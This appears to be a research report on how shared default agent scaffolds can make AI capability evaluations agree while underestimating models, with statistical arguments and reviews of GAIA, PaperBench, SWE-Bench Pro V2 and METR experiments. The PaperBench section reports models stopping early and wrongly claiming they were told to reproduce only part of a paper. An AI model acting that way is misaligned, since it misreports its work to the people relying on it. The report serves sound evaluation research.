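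CAISI's budget may well be more generous than AISI's cap. Suppose an agent adds 2,500 tokens to the conversation at every step and writes 500 of them itself. If AISI counts everything the model reads, its cap would last about 45 steps, while CAISI's budget would last about 180. But if the model had a 200,000-token context window, react() would by default end the run after 80 steps, with about three-quarters of CAISI's budget unused. AISI doesn't explain how it counts tokens, so nobody outside the institutes can say which test is stricter.

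A more basic limitation is that most of these reports cover only one scaffold per model, unlike METR's test of Claude Code and Codex. They can therefore show which evaluators might share a blind spot, but not whether it exists or how large it is.

### Shared defaults outside Inspect

Evaluators can share a scaffold without installing Inspect by using another project's default agent, much as Inspect users do when they call react(). The SWE-bench team offers mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small agent that works through a command line, and uses it to compare models on one of its leaderboards. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, also comes with a default agent.

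The defaults are also similar. mini-SWE-agent and react() have different prompts and tools, but both are plain loops. An evaluator who ran both would still know little about what the model could do with better memory, helper agents or a way to check its own work.

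## How a shared scaffold affects agreement and error, in theory

Simple arithmetic shows how much a shared scaffold might distort evaluators' scores and what an experiment would have to measure to detect the distortion.

### A simple model of a score

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that each evaluator's result is

score = best achievable score − shortfall + run noise

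The shortfall depends on both the model and the scaffold. Run noise, the chance variation between runs, can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, made by three models under two scaffolds, and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. Some noise remained even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next word.

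Suppose the shortfall varies across scaffolds with variance τ², and the noise has variance s². One evaluator's score then has variance σ² = τ² + s². The shortfall's share of that variance, ρ = τ²/σ², is also the correlation between the errors of two evaluators who use the same scaffold.

If n evaluators each picked a scaffold independently, averaging their scores would shrink both sources of error, and the variance of the average would be σ²/n. If they share a scaffold, they all have the same shortfall, and averaging shrinks only the noise:

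variance of the average = τ² + s²/n = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of independent evaluators, which is the number of truly independent ones whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* applies it to surveys that take several observations at each site, where observations from the same site resemble each other and so add less information than independent ones would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise concluded that any set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

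Suppose that shortfalls vary between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that run noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Then σ² is 109, ρ is about 0.92, and five evaluators who share a scaffold count as about 1.07 independent ones. Their average is typically off by 10.1 points, hardly better than the 10.4 points of a single evaluator. Yet their scores would agree closely, with an average gap of only about 7 points between the highest and the lowest. A reader who estimated the uncertainty from this scatter alone would give the average a standard error of 1.3 points, less than a seventh of the correct value.

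Adding evaluators would help little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.09 in this example. If each evaluator did nine times as many runs, the noise would fall to 1 point and the five would count as only 1.01. The effective number would fall because there would be almost no noise left for the other evaluators to average out, not because anyone's score would be worse.

Researchers have used the same formula on panels of language models that grade other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 counted as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges counted as 3.51, and that using different model families or prompt styles didn't eliminate the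 shared errors. These panels combined different models. Evaluators who run one model under one scaffold have much more in common, so a ρ of 0.92 is plausible, although nobody has measured it.

The formulas also leave out the average shortfall. Variance measures only how much shortfalls differ between scaffolds, so it can be small even if every scaffold falls short by a lot. If the scaffolds that evaluators tend to write lose 15 points on average, then the average result from a hundred independent evaluators would still be about 15 points too low. Averaging results from different scaffolds removes the error specific to each one, but not the loss they have in common.

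### When sharing a scaffold helps

A shared scaffold is much more useful for comparing models than for measuring one. The gap between the scores of two models, X and Y, is

gap in best achievable scores − (X's shortfall − Y's shortfall) + noise

If the scaffold lowers both models' scores by the same amount, say 20 points, the gap between them is still right, apart from noise. This is the argument for AISI's fixed simple scaffold, and it is a good one if the reductions are equal.

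When a scaffold affects some models more than others, the shortfalls don't fully cancel. In a small test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last of three models under ReAct, though the noise in a single run was about as large as the differences between scaffolds.

The 10-point variation in the invented example can be split into a part that affects both models equally (8 points) and a part specific to each model (6 points) to show how much an interaction matters. The variances add up, since 64 + 36 = 100. Each evaluator tests both models with the same scaffold.

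| Who runs the tests | Typical error in one model's score | Typical error in the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 10.4 | 9.5 |
| Five evaluators with one shared scaffold | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Five evaluators with five separate scaffolds | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Without any interaction, the error in the gap would be only 4.2 points for one evaluator and 1.9 points for five, whether or not the five shared a scaffold.

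So a comparison of two models is fair if each evaluator tests both with its own scaffold, even if the scaffolds differ between evaluators. The part of the shortfall common to both models then cancels within each evaluator's results, and the interactions between model and scaffold average out across evaluators. If all five evaluators use the same scaffold, the same interaction stays in every result.

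Sharing a scaffold helps when different evaluators test different models, or when an institute compares a new model with one it tested two years ago and can no longer run. If one institute tests X and another tests Y, the typical error in the gap is 14.8 points with separate scaffolds and 9.5 points with a shared one. This reduction depends on the two models' shortfalls rising and falling together. If how well a scaffold suits X is unrelated to how well it suits Y, sharing doesn't reduce the error, and if scaffolds that suit X tend to be bad for Y, sharing increases it.

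### Why separately built scaffolds fail together

The example treated separately built scaffolds as independent, which is too optimistic. Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to each other and the programs vote on each output. The vote catches errors only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

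Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, worked out when that would be true. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs, and writing p for the average failure rate, gives

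probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, both would fail on a random input with probability p². This happens only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Otherwise their failures are correlated, even if the programmers work in complete isolation. A low failure rate does not by itself make the failures independent, because independence depends on how evenly the difficulty is spread. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected from independent coins.

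The same reasoning applies to scaffolds, with tasks in place of inputs. Suppose half the tasks are easy and scaffolds never miss them, while the other half are hard and each scaffold misses them 40% of the time. One scaffold then misses 20% of all tasks. Independence predicts that two scaffolds would both miss 4%, but they both miss 8%, because they both miss each hard task 16% of the time. Three scaffolds all miss 3.2%, four times the 0.8% that independence predicts.

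Extra scaffolds therefore help, but less than they would if their errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a voting system needed seventeen programs to be as reliable as five that failed independently.

They also found that adding programs can make a vote worse. If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, the failing programs are more likely to win the vote in a larger panel. The majority result among evaluators is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do in agent tests. If 60% of scaffolds fail a task, a majority of five will fail it 68% of the time, but at least one of the five will solve it 92% of the time.

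Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how unevenly difficulty is spread in real software. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program.

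Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and on two of those, eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 127 cases where two or more failed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

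About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and some were shared across the two universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not blame the specification or the students' similar backgrounds.

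They limited their conclusion to this one application. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Even so, the result fits the theory well, and people who write agent scaffolds have more in common than these students did. They read the same papers, copy each other's prompts, and some start from react().

Unlike the students' programs, all the scaffolds in a test call the same model. Two scaffolds may both fail a task because the model can't do it with any scaffold. They may also both fail because the task requires something that neither builder thought of, such as a way to save notes before the context window fills. The joint failure looks the same in both cases. Only a success under another scaffold can show that the model is able to do the task, and evaluators may never find that scaffold.

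Eckhardt and Lee's result is also an average over randomly chosen programs. Two particular programs can fail on entirely different inputs, so deliberate variety might do better than independent work. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Littlewood and Miller later argued that using different development methods may improve reliability. A second scaffold would probably be more useful if it were designed around the weaknesses of the first than if another team simply wrote one from scratch.

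### Older warnings about shared methods

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before software engineers did. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguished reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which is agreement between very different ones. They saw the difference as a matter of degree. They also described every test as a "trait-method unit", because the score depends on both the trait and the way of measuring it. With only one method, nobody can tell how much of the score comes from each.

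Their examples show how strong a method's influence can be. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, peers' ratings of courtesy and of honesty had a correlation of 0.74, while peers' ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13. Two different traits measured by the same method correlated far more strongly than the same trait measured by two methods.

For agents, this means that five institutes running react() unchanged are checking reliability. Two teams running plain loops with different prompts are only slightly closer to checking validity. Campbell and Fiske's advice to measure several traits also applies here. If models that do well on hacking tasks also do well on research and programming tasks, evaluators might conclude that a general ability explains all three results. But if all the tests used a scaffold that stops when the context window fills,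 the scores might rise together mainly because some models have longer windows.

The analogy with psychology doesn't hold when the methods disagree. In psychology, a method can raise or lower a score, so disagreement casts doubt on both methods. A scaffold can only hide ability, so evaluators can believe the higher score even when scaffolds disagree, provided that the successes are genuine.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closer parallel called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate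 on its list.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, two competing firms can both be worse off when they hire with an algorithm that is more accurate than their own staff. However accurate the staff are, there is a slightly more accurate algorithm that each firm would be right to choose whatever its rival did, even though the two would hire better people if both relied on their staff. This happens because, when both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own staff's ranking instead, it would get an independent opinion, and the top remaining candidate on that ranking may well be better.

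As in hiring, each evaluator may be right to choose the default scaffold because it beats anything they would have time to write, but the group still loses independent opinions. The firms lose because they compete for candidates, whereas several evaluators can make the same finding, such as that a model can break into a network. Evaluators instead lose information, because a second test with the same scaffold adds little to the first. Even for hiring, the size of the harm is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

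*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures monoculture as the rate at which every decision-maker rejects the same person, divided by the rate expected if they rejected people independently. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the example where two scaffolds miss the same 8% of tasks and independence predicts 4%, the ratio is 2.

Bommasani and colleagues trained several models on loan and census data to test whether sharing components makes models fail the same people more often. Groups of models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people than groups trained on different records from the same source, although the average error rates were nearly identical. Evaluators should therefore look for shared failures in task-by-task results, because average scores may not reveal them. Shared foundation models (large general models that developers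 adapt to particular jobs) gave mixed results. In image recognition, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Evaluators also need to measure the effect of a shared scaffold.

When evaluators apply the ratio to scaffolds, a high value may just mean that the benchmark has many tasks the model can't do. The model fails those tasks under every scaffold, and the failures accurately reflect its ability.

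### Counting the tasks that a scaffold misses

A second scaffold almost always solves some tasks that the default missed, but a second run of the default would also solve some of them. The repeat-run correction is to run the default again and count how many of the missed tasks it solves. Only the missed tasks that the second scaffold solves beyond that number are evidence of a blind spot in the default.

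Suppose the default scaffold misses 20 of 100 tasks and another scaffold solves 12 of those. If a repeat run of the default solves none of the 20, the default fails them consistently and the new scaffold accounts for all 12. If the repeat run also solves 12, the new scaffold adds nothing beyond a second try. If the repeat run solves 7, the new scaffold accounts for an estimated 5. The comparison is also fair on cost if each run has the same token budget, since the evaluator pays for two runs either way.

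This corrected count can still hide something. If the default solves a task with probability a and the other scaffold with probability b, the expected difference on that task is

(1 − a)(b − a)

Replacing the default scaffold lowers scores on tasks that suit the default better, and these losses can cancel out real gains on other tasks, so it is better to run both scaffolds several times and compare them task by task. Even then, ten failures in a row don't prove that the default can't do a task, because a scaffold that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

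On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% under each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of 39 tasks. At that success rate, two runs of a single scaffold would differ on about 11.5 tasks on average if every task were equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so two runs would normally differ on fewer. The scaffolds therefore probably account for some of the 12 differences, but chance could account for many of them, and repeat runs would be needed to tell how many.

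*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analysed 2,160 agent runs and attributed about 54% of the variance in scores to run-to-run noise, even after excluding runs that weren't genuine attempts. Results were much less consistent on one task than on the others. A comparison with one run per scaffold can't distinguish a weak scaffold from an unlucky run, and it is least reliable on tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

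### The best score or the average

The best score across several scaffolds is a better guide to what a model can do than the mean score. Suppose that three scaffolds would score 40%, 45% and 60% if evaluators ran them often enough for the noise to average out. The mean is 48%, but anyone, including an attacker, can get 60% by choosing the third scaffold. The mean also depends on which scaffolds evaluators happened to try, so adding a bad one would lower it without making the model any less capable. The mean is better for predicting how the model would do for someone who picks one of those scaffolds at random.

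The highest observed score, however, tends to be too high, because it usually reflects good luck as well as a good scaffold. If five scaffolds are equally good and run noise is 3 points, the best of the five scores will average 3.5 points above the true value. With ten scaffolds, the excess grows to 4.6 points. An evaluator who tries enough scaffolds could therefore report a gain over the default when none exists. The bias is largest when the scaffolds are about equally good. In the 40, 45 and 60 case it nearly disappears, because the best scaffold would score highest almost every time without any luck.

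Evaluators can remove the bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of runs and reporting its score from a fresh set, because the luck that helped it get chosen won't affect the new runs. Ideally the fresh runs would use different tasks, since a scaffold tuned on one set of tasks may suit those tasks better than others.

Some evaluations should count success on any of several attempts, because an attacker who can check each attempt needs only one to succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends reporting pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as an optimistic bound alongside the single-attempt rate. At a 20% success rate, pass@10 is 89% if the attempts are independent. An evaluator who reports pass@10 for a new scaffold has to report it for the default too, or the gain from extra attempts will look like an effect of the new scaffold.

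## Experiments that change or replace the default scaffold

In June 2026, Starace compared a default agent from Inspect Evals with two other scaffolds on the same models and tasks. The gaps between scaffolds ranged from almost nothing to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, task difficulty and how crashed runs were handled.

### The GAIA default against two rivals

GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. The default scaffold was the unmodified ReAct agent that Inspect Evals supplies for GAIA.

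Starace wrote the two alternative scaffolds in Inspect. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model plans the next steps in one role, carries them out with tools in a second, and reviews the answer in a third, either accepting it or asking for more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a full plan without any tools, then carries it out in a new conversation that includes the plan. The same model plays every role.

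The study gave five models three attempts each at every question, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and the method of analysis before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with crashed runs counted as failures. The figures in brackets leave out runs that ended because of an error in Anthropic's web-fetching tool.

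| Model | Level | Default (ReAct) | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 46 | 46 (48) | 23 (23) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66 | 73 (79) | 73 (80) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83 | 76 (81) | 70 (84) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 79 | 83 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81 | 84 | 85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31 | 43 (51) | 22 (24) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52 | 62 (74) | 60 (71) |
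| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 56 | 70 (84) | 66 (82) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

At Level 2, the default scaffold scored lowest for every model except Haiku. The gap was clearest for Gemini, which scored 69% under the default and 86% under planner-then-executor. All of Gemini's runs finished, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 9 to 24 points, so crashes and chance are both unlikely explanations. Longer output doesn't explain the other scaffolds' advantage either, since they averaged about 3,000 output tokens per Level 2 run across the five models, compared with about 4,800 for the default.

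Haiku, by contrast, scored 46% at Level 1 with the default and 23% with planner-then-executor. An evaluator might well have chosen planner-then-executor, since planning first sounds like an improvement, but Haiku did better with the default, as the quality hypothesis predicts. Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points at Level 1 for at least one model, and Haiku is the only model with a gap that large however the crashed runs are treated.

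For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the Level 1 gaps were only 4 and 6 points. Starace defines the gap as the best of the three scores minus the worst, so chance alone will make it positive. Judging by the study's confidence intervals for pairs of scaffolds, three equally good scaffolds would typically show a gap of about 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 5 or 6 for Gemini. The Level 1 results are therefore no evidence that the default scaffold lowered either model's score. At Level 2, GPT-5.5's gap was 6 points, and no two of the three scaffolds' scores were reliably different.

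### Why Opus 4.7's gap is 14 points or 28

Opus 4.7 answered 56% of its Level 2 attempts correctly with the default scaffold and 70% (180 of 258) with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 14 points. But 43 of the planner-actor-rater runs ended because Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that Anthropic's published software library did not recognise. Excluding those runs raises the planner-actor-rater score to 84% (180 of 215) and the gap to 28 points. Starace reports both gaps and treats 28 points as the corrected figure.

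Neither figure is quite right. Counting the lost runs as failures attributes a fault in the provider's software to the scaffold. Leaving them out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is doubtful. Starace found the error in conversations that Inspect had compacted, removing earlier web addresses. Compaction happens in long runs, which are probably more common on hard questions. If the 43 lost runs had succeeded only as often as runs with the default scaffold, the gap would be about 23 points.

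A third analysis keeps only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold finished at least once, and it gives 13.7 points. It still counts the crashed runs on those questions as failures, so it has the same bias as the first analysis and is not good evidence for the lower figure.

The study lost 314 runs to this error, all with the two alternative scaffolds running Anthropic's models. The default scaffold was unaffected, presumably because it didn't use the provider's web tools.

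### Was it the loop or the tools?

The default gave the model a shell, Python and Inspect's web browser. Both alternatives gave it a web search tool, a shell, Python and a text editor. Starace had planned to use the same tools throughout, but ran the default with the tools Inspect Evals provides. Comparing the default with either alternative therefore measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools. The browser may be why the default made 22 tool calls per Level 2 run, against 9 and 6 for the alternatives, since a model may need several browser steps to get what one search returns.

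The results for Opus and Sonnet suggest that the tools accounted for much of the improvement over the default. The two rivals use the same tools in quite different structures, and at Level 2 their scores were within 5 points for both models. Excluding the flagged runs, they beat the default by 27 to 28 points on Opus and 19 to 22 on Sonnet. It would be a coincidence if two such different structures each added almost the same amount. But structure clearly mattered for the other two models with large gaps. With the same tools, Gemini scored 11 points higher at Level 2 under planner-then-executor than under planner-actor-rater, and Haiku scored 20 points lower.

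How much this weakens the study depends on the question being asked. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, runs each scaffold as released and counts its prompts, tool formats and stopping rules as part of it. By that standard Starace's test is fair, because an evaluator who uses the GAIA default unchanged gets the browser along with the loop. It isn't a fair test of ReAct, though, since keeping the loop and swapping the browser for a search tool might have recovered most of Opus's lost points. The result also doesn't carry over to react(), which comes with no tools except submit().

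*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a small test on τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. Of the benchmark's four built-in scaffolds, ReAct scored lowest with all three models, by as much as 27 points, though that is only 4 of 15 tasks. The consistency across models is more interesting than the size of any gap, but the results aren't independent because all three models faced the same 15 tasks.

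Starace also turned off reasoning, the extended thinking that current models can do before acting. The registered plan had it on, but pilot runs showed that the cost would rise unpredictably. A model that can't think at length may gain more from a scaffold that makes it write a plan, in which case the gaps would be smaller for evaluators who leave reasoning on. The experiment couldn't test this because reasoning was off throughout.

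The study has other limitations. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all with Anthropic's models. GAIA's validation answers are public, so models may have memorised some, and an agent with a better search tool could conceivably have found them online. The study's only author also wrote both rival scaffolds, and the results need replicating with the same tools and with reasoning turned on. Starace has published the code and logs, which should make that fairly easy.

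### Do stronger models lose less?

Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. With the flagged runs left out, the gap for the Claude models fell as predicted at Level 1, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. In a regression on all the runs, scaffold effects differed between models by more than chance would explain. With the flagged runs left out, Opus also gained more from the structured scaffolds than most other models. Starace concludes that the prediction failed and that the gap is "not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

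The conclusion depends heavily on Opus at Level 2, and therefore on the disputed runs. If those count as failures, Opus has a gap of 14 points and Haiku has a gap of 20. The registered prediction was that the three flagship models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) would have smaller gaps than Haiku and Sonnet. On a simple average they did, at both levels and under every treatment of the crashes. At Level 2, the flagships' average gap was 12 points, compared with 15 for Haiku and Sonnet, when crashes counted as failures, and 17 compared with 24 when the flagged runs were removed. Five models are too few to settle the question.

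The best-minus-worst gap is also a poor measure of how much a default lowers scores, because it can be large even when the default scores highest. For Haiku at Level 2, the worst scaffold was planner-then-executor, 9 points below the default. The gain from replacing the default with planner-actor-rater is a more direct measure. With crashes counted as failures, the gain was 11 points for Haiku, 10 for Sonnet, 14 for Opus, 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, which shows no trend with ability. Without the flagged runs, it was 19, 22 and 28 points for the three Claude models, rising with ability, which is the opposite of the prediction.

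Starace also predicted that multi-agent scaffolds would beat ReAct only on the harder questions, and that planning would help with questions that involve reading files. The first prediction held for the Claude models but not clearly for the others. The second did not hold, but only 16 questions came with documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with the default scaffold.

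Even so, two of the three flagship models, Opus and Gemini, scored at least 14 points higher on the harder questions with a scaffold other than the default. An evaluator who ran only the default would have underestimated both.

### Agents that stop too early

An experiment in *PaperBench* (Giulio Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) better shows how a simple agent can fail. (Giulio Starace is not the Jason Starace of the GAIA study.) The researchers, at OpenAI, ran their paper-reproduction benchmark with two agents. They built the simple one, BasicAgent, by modifying Inspect's basic_agent(). They renamed the submit tool "end task" to discourage models from calling it too soon, removed old messages when the context window was nearly full, added a tool for reading long files in pages, and rewrote the system prompt after trial runs.

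All models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still often stopped well before the 12-hour limit, claiming that they were done or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Many wrongly explained that they had been told to reproduce only part of the paper.

The team then built IterativeAgent, which has no tool for ending the task. At every step it prompts the model to take only the next step towards reproducing the paper. Scores are the weighted percentage of requirements met, averaged over three runs per paper.

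| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

The change reversed the order of the two best models, with o1 scoring well behind Claude under BasicAgent and well ahead under IterativeAgent. The standard errors in *PaperBench* are below one point, so these results are unlikely to be noise, and they are an unusually clear example of a model-by-scaffold interaction.

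The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The OpenAI team suspected that its new prompts suited OpenAI's own reasoning models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed the early exit from BasicAgent and left the prompts alone, but they didn't test this. Running for longer doesn't seem to be the main cause of o1's gain. On four of the papers, o1's score under IterativeAgent mostly levelled off after the first hour, and extending the limit from 12 to 36 hours on all the papers raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

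The default reminder to continue in Inspect's react() doesn't help when a model submits too early, which is how the models in *PaperBench* mostly quit. Those models are all long out of date, and current ones may be more persistent.

In experiments on an open-ended task, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt for a poem-writing model so that its poems would score highly with a hidden judge. The agent could spend a fixed budget on getting scores from the judge. The baseline agent, with no extra prompt and an unchanged scaffold, spent a smaller share of larger budgets. In an added prompt, the researchers told the model that near-perfect scores were possible and gave it some general advice on searching. They also changed the scaffold so that whenever the agent submitted, it was shut down and its files and a summary were passed to a fresh agent. Together, the two changes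 roughly doubled the score at every budget.

That baseline isn't Inspect's default. The scaffold seems to have been built on Pi, a coding agent, and nobody ran react() on these tasks. The added prompt also included the fact that the task was learnable, which the baseline didn't have. That information alone raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.13 to 0.41, but an evaluator (or an attacker) facing a new problem usually doesn't have it. At one budget, the versions that reset the context used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the prompt alone, so part of the gain would disappear under a token cap.

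Some obvious changes to the scaffold easily beat the baseline, but others failed. A scaffold that withheld the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its budget led the model to waste its remaining budget on large, pointless batches. Another responded to every submission by telling the model to work harder. In 13 of 15 such runs, the model wrote that it had run out of ideas, typically with more than half the budget left. An elaborate design with a manager and sub-agents gave no gain.

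### A coding test where cost moved more than accuracy

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences on software tasks. They ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks under three scaffolds, with 50 minutes per task. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and don't limit how long a command can run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

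| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Of the three, mini-SWE-agent is the most similar to react(), and it never did significantly worse than the other two. The only large effect was with Pi, where Inkling scored 6 points lower than with mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than with OpenCode. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold, 0.4% to the interaction between model and scaffold, 2.7% to the model, 32% to the tasks, and the rest to variation between runs.

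This is good evidence for the UK AI Security Institute's claim that a plain loop is hard to beat, but it comes from tasks these models can nearly always do. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 failed fewer than 5% of them, so no scaffold could have raised their scores by 6 points, let alone 28. The benchmark's subset of 51 hard tasks left more room for improvement. Depending on the scaffold, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, and Inkling solved 21, 29 or 32.

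The task-by-task results show why the repeat-run correction matters. GLM-5.3 failed 28 tasks with mini-SWE-agent but solved 21 of them with Pi. It failed 22 tasks with Pi but solved 15 of those with mini-SWE-agent. Two runs of the same scaffold might differ by about as much, so the 21 tasks alone don't establish a large blind spot in mini-SWE-agent, the simpler scaffold. The study counted only one attempt per combination, which is too few to check how much repeat runs differ.

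Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number under every scaffold. The difference for Kimi K3 barely affected its scores because Dan and colleagues limited time, not tokens. Under a cap like AISI's 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 might have looked weaker under mini-SWE-agent than under Pi, although with enough tokens it was, if anything, slightly better. A scaffold that barely affects scores at one token budget can therefore distort them at another.

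Agents wrote 1.6 to 2 times as much in the median failed run as in the median successful one. Early quitting therefore wasn't the problem in these runs, and a scaffold that kept agents going for longer would probably have helped little.

The comparison also had small faults that are easy to mistake for a difference in ability. Pi and OpenCode would not install on some of the task images until the team patched them. Both also put a different version of Node.js in the agent's path than the grader used, which caused 13 of the 5,778 attempts to fail. That is a very small share, but it matters slightly on a benchmark where scaffolds differ by one or two points.

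Older figures for coding agents are larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring in which changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. The spread for the later Kimi K3 on SWE-Bench Pro V2 was 1.7 points. AISI's possible explanations for the narrowing gap on SWE-bench could also apply here, or the monitoring may have included some bad scaffolds.

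*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compared published coding scores and found that a scaffold's complexity does not predict how well it works. It suggests that the design of the tools matters more than the number of features. The scores come from different teams with different settings, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it is consistent with Inkling's results, which were better with a bare command line than with Pi's extra tools.

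### METR's tuning in 2024

METR had tried to measure the value of better scaffolds much earlier, in a March 2024 study. It ran the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in a series of increasingly elaborate agents on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration, questions from GAIA and rough numerical estimates. The simplest agent had two tools, for running shell commands and Python. The most elaborate had tools for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning. It also generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

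The simplest agent succeeded on 30% of the tasks and the most elaborate on 38%. METR reports that the 8-point gain is not statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 6 points on each score. If the two scores were independent, the gain could be between zero and about 16 points, so the results don't rule out a gap as large as the 14 points that Opus 4.7 showed in the GAIA test. By comparison, OpenAI's further training had raised the success rate in the same simple agent from 5% to 30%.

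METR took this as tentative evidence that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. It said the estimate might be too low because its techniques were idiosyncratic, it could only fine-tune through OpenAI's public service, and the tasks weren't aimed at dangerous abilities, where developers may have left more room for improvement. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". The models are more than three years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

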